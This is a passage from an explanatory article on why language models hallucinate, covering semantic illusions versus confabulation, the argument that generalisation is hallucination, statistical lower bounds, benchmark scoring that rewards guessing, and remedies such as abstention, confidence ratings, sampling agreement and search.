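- It is expressed uncertainty if no attempt is correct but at least one expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models make similar errors when associations in the prompt outweigh a fact they have learned. In a confabulation, by contrast, the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it, as when it is asked about a made-up entity.

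They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions without access to other sources. The wrong answers divided as follows:

| Instructions used | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only instructions to answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also one that allows "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most of the wrong answers were therefore to questions that the models answered correctly in at least one other attempt. For most of the other questions, the models answered "I don't know" once an instruction allowed it. The share of semantic illusions did not fall, partly because a single correct answer is by definition enough to put a question in that category, and an additional instruction can't remove it.

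Some of the semantic illusions may be lucky guesses. For a typical question in this category, Gemma answered only 17% of 30 rewordings correctly, and Llama 13%. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts.

The test also doesn't measure whether an association caused the error. A model may have stored a fact in a form it can recall only when the question is worded in certain ways, as in the experiments with invented biographies, and the test would count the resulting error as a semantic illusion too. Confabulations can include errors about facts that a model has read but can't recall in reverse, since rewording a question doesn't usually change its direction.

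There is some evidence that the categories differ in more than their definitions. Kim and colleagues applied existing methods for reducing hallucination to the original questions, without giving the methods the rewordings or the categories. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected.

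## Telling a supported inference from a guess

The same process can produce both sound inferences and false claims. In Huang and colleagues' one-layer theory, a model uses the same calculation to extend "speaks French" and "codes in Java" to new people. Some researchers conclude that generalisation and hallucination are the same process, which would mean that developers can't reduce hallucination without making models worse at inferring facts that weren't in their training data.

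### The argument that generalisation is hallucination

The argument has three steps:

1. Generalisations and hallucinations are both predictions that go beyond the training data.
2. A model produces both from the same learned structure.
3. Anything that reduces hallucination will therefore reduce generalisation too.

Wong (2025) gives the strongest form of this argument in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*. All possible three-word sentences can be arranged in a cube, with one cell for each. The training text fills in a few of the cells, but a trained model gives a probability to all of them. Training corrects the model's prediction of the third word only for opening word pairs that occur in the text, so nothing forces the cells for other pairs towards zero. Wong calls a sentence an artifact if it is absent from the training data but the model gives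 its last word a probability of at least 95%.

Suppose a model has read "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese". The cells for "cheese" form a small grid, with a row each for "mouse" and "mice" and a column each for "eats" and "eat":

Training text: (1, 0) and (0, 1)

Blanks filled in: (1, 1) and (1, 1)

The second grid is simpler because both of its rows are the same. A model that learns it will also complete "mouse eat" with "cheese", which would probably satisfy a user who had typed those words. If the model has instead read that Jack and Jill are siblings and that Jane and John are siblings, the grid is identical, but filling in the blanks makes Jack and John siblings too, which the text does not imply. Wong argues that the model can't tell the two cases apart, because only an outside standard makes one a generalisation and the other a hallucination.

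In experiments on 400 random datasets, a very small model produced 5 to 20 times as many artifacts as its training data had sentences. Models with fewer parameters produced more, but even the larger ones produced over ten times as many as there were training sentences.

### Where the argument fails

The first step is true but proves little. Wong acknowledges that the slogan is "vacuously true" if both words mean only predictions outside the training set. The sentence "Raul lives in France" may also be absent from the training text, but it follows from two facts in that text, so it is not a hallucination in either usual sense.

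The second step is often but not always true. Wong notes that artifacts explain only fabricated claims, and a model that fails to reverse a fact or chain two facts has the opposite problem of not applying a relation where it should. Even when the mechanism is the same, the results may not be equally justified. A linear map can give France as the country for both Lyon and a town the model knows nothing about, but only the answer for Lyon depends on information about the place.

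A language model is trained on a lot of text about families, including text showing that two people are not usually siblings just because each has a sibling. Wong's small models had no such information. Their training sentences were random, so there was no real pattern to find, and the experiments can't show how many useful inferences a model would lose if it produced fewer artifacts.

The third step holds for some remedies but not others. Some changes remove both kinds of output. For example, when Huang and colleagues merged two matrices, their model stopped drawing any inferences about new people. But a developer can also keep the learned relations and change only when the model states an answer.

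Results from the company Artificial Analysis suggest that this can work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for both, at 55% for the newer model and 56% for the older one. The newer model therefore avoided a wrong answer on about one question in six while losing hardly any correct ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate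 of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was slightly more accurate.

These results contradict the claim that fewer hallucinations must mean fewer correct answers. They don't show whether the claim holds for recombined facts, because the test covers facts that could have been stated in a model's training data. A model that had learned to decline more often might also decline to infer which language Raul speaks.

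### Why some errors follow from statistics

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without referring to how models represent relations. Any language model can serve as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, this classifier will make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate.

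Birthdays are an extreme case because no pattern connects them to anything else about a person. A model can give the right date only if it has read it. To estimate how often it will face a birthday it has not read, the theory uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new. For facts like these, the proof gives the following bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

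error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − D

S is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and S at 20%, the bound is:

0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − D = 0.18 − D

Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, so it tends to keep D small. A model with a small D will therefore give false birthdays at least about 18% of the time, even if its training text contains no errors.

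The bound covers only arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They add that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause false claims about facts that appear more than once, or about systematic facts such as sums. The bound therefore helps to explain invented attributes, but not why a model names the wrong country for Indianapolis or fails to reverse a fact it has read many times. The last two failures fit better in a separate category that Kalai and colleagues use for errors made because a model is poorly suited to a task.

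They also reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it could not infer anything about Raul that was not in its database, so the example also supports part of the identity argument.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too rarely because developers want high scores on popular tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On such a test, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns none.

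They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting points for wrong answers:

penalty = t / (1 − t)

expected score = p − (1 − p) × penalty

Here p is the probability that the answer is correct. The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. To see the effect, suppose that a model's inference about Mary's native language has a 95% chance of being right, that "Raul speaks French" has an 80% chance and that "Raul codes in Java" has a 30% chance:

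| Threshold | Penalty | Java, 30% | French, 80% | Mary, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt this kind of scoring, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence beside the many that reward guessing. One widely used ranking, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), has moved slightly in this direction. Its latest version gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not hallucinating.

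Mehri and Schütze object to a different standard, which they find implicit in much research on hallucination. Under this standard, a model should state only what its training text states or entails, even if some errors are mathematically unavoidable. They agree that false outputs are undesirable, but a model following this standard would have to say that it doesn't know Mary's native language, although the evidence points strongly to French.

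The two positions can be reconciled. The proposed scoring would still reward the answer about Mary at a threshold of 0.9, because it doesn't require an inference to be certain. Mehri and Schütze don't say how much uncertainty is acceptable, and the threshold specifies this. Neither position solves the problem of overconfident models, which will answer at any threshold.

### Measuring support by the evidence for a relation

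A claim is supported to the extent that the evidence available to the model shows that the relation holds for similar subjects. The model also needs a fact to start from, and it has none for the made-up star Bolo-03459. For "Raul codes in Java", it has the fact that Raul lives in Paris, but only a coincidence among a few other people connects Paris with Java.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a measurement:

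illusory pattern perception = perceived strength of a relation − strength that the evidence supports

The researchers gave three tasks to nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2, and to 100 people per task. In the first, participants read about good and bad acts in two communities of animals, then chose a teammate from one of them. One community had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the other had 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions were the same. The second task was similar, but participants chose between investing in a larger or a smaller company. In the third, they read about events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge of emails and a decision about a promotion, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

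| | No illusory pattern | People | Average of models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rating of the connection | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

The choices are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who prefers a well-documented option might choose the larger community without believing that its members behave better. A common method for estimating a proportion from few cases adds one good and one bad act to each count, and this also slightly favours the larger community, at 68% compared with 67%. When Mai and colleagues made the larger community's record slightly worse, the models still chose it more often in seven of eight comparisons, which is harder to justify.

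The researchers also varied the evidence. GPT-5.2 gave an average rating of 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection, 6.24 when the evidence was ambiguous and 6.98 when records confirmed the connection. It therefore responded to the evidence, but rated ambiguous connections almost as highly as confirmed ones. Written reasoning lowered the average rating, but it stayed above the human level.

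All of this evidence was in the prompt. Nobody has made the same measurement for relations learned in training, where the strength of the evidence would be much harder to determine. The experiments with invented people come closest, since the researchers knew exactly how many examples each relation had.

### How often current models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models that guess least are not the most accurate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two most accurate models in November, but Claude Fable 5.2's published scores imply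 a hallucination rate of about 57%.

A high rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers, because the rate leaves out everything the model got right. The net score in the following table is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Some of the other figures follow from the published ones by arithmetic and are approximate:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
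|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

The best model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score when each error subtracts one point. If each error subtracted nine points, as with a threshold of 0.9, Gemini 4 Argon would come first with about 30 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score below zero. The models might have answered differently if they had known about such a penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state it.

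The hallucination rate is also an imperfect measure of guessing. It counts lucky guesses as correct answers, and it doesn't distinguish facts the model learned wrongly from claims it made up.

### Stated confidence

One remedy is to ask a model to rate its confidence in each answer and disregard answers rated below a chosen threshold. This works best when the model has little information, since even Zucchet and colleagues' overconfident model had lower confidence in its answers about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones.

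Wang, Dong and colleagues found that confidence is much less useful for detecting a false answer that comes from a strong association, because the association also makes the model more certain. A model may therefore be confident when it wrongly says that a person named Petkov was born in Russia, or that penguins fly if it has learned mainly that birds fly. Later training can also make confidence less reliable. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model using ratings of its answers.

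Someone with access to a model's internals can look for other warning signs. One is a highly linear relation combined with an unfamiliar subject. Another is a large weight between answers that do not belong together, such as Indianapolis and India.

### Agreement across samples

Asking a model the same question several times can expose a guess without access to its internals. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday three times, it gave three different dates, a clear sign that it was guessing. If it had picked dates at random, the chance of all three matching would have been 1 in 365², or about 1 in 133,000.

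Agreement between repeated answers shows that a model has a strong preference, which may come from a fact, a real pattern or a coincidence. A model that gives "Russia" a probability of 90% for every surname ending in "-kov" will answer "Russia" three times in a row 73% of the time. A model can also repeat an answer because it has learned a misleading link between a city and a country, or because it always gives the better-known of two answers.

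Rewording the question catches more errors than repeating it. In Kim, Gal and colleagues' test, the models corrected most of their wrong answers in at least one other attempt, though some of those corrections were probably luck. Rewording helps less when a model can recall a fact in only one direction, because most rewordings ask for the fact in the same direction as the original question. For a two-hop question, asking for each fact separately or having the model write out its steps can reveal a wrong bridge entity, which is the entity that links the two facts.

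### Looking the fact up

A model with a search tool can check many recombined facts against a source. This is the most direct remedy for invented attributes, and it can also correct a claim that overlooks an exception if the source mentions the exception. Search also makes reversal and chaining easier, because models can usually reverse or combine facts that are in the prompt.

However, the model has to detect when it needs to search. In about a third of cases in Bronder's experiment, the model answered without the evidence it needed, even though it had a tool that could supply it. Kalai and colleagues add that the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing.

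Search has a more basic limit when the claim is a statistical inference. If no document states Mary's native language, a search can find more evidence about her schooling and work, but it can't confirm the conclusion. A search would also find nothing about whether Raul codes in Java, so the absence of a source does not by itself separate a good inference from a bad one. The ratings in Mai and colleagues' study suggest that a model may overestimate how strongly facts are connected, even when it has been given those facts.

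### Training a model to abstain

Declining to answer is a good response when the model has no relevant fact. In Kim, Gal and colleagues' test, allowing "I don't know" removed most confabulations but did not reduce the share of semantic illusions. When a question requires reversing a fact or chaining facts together, abstaining can prevent a false claim, but the model still won't use the facts it has.

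Abstention also depends on the model detecting that it lacks the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed at a paper by Andrej Karpathy because his name was familiar to it. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that their models declined fewer questions about unknown people when surnames were a stronger clue to the answer. If nine in ten people with a surname fit the pattern, some of these answers are reasonable inferences, and the model's error is leaving out the remaining doubt.

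Wong suggests training models on word combinations that do not occur in the text, each followed by a special token meaning "unsupported". Nobody could label every missing combination, so developers would have to choose a sample. A random sample would probably include true inferences such as "Raul speaks French", and labelling these as unsupported would teach the model not to draw them. To avoid this, developers would have to decide for each relation whether the evidence justifies extending it to new cases.
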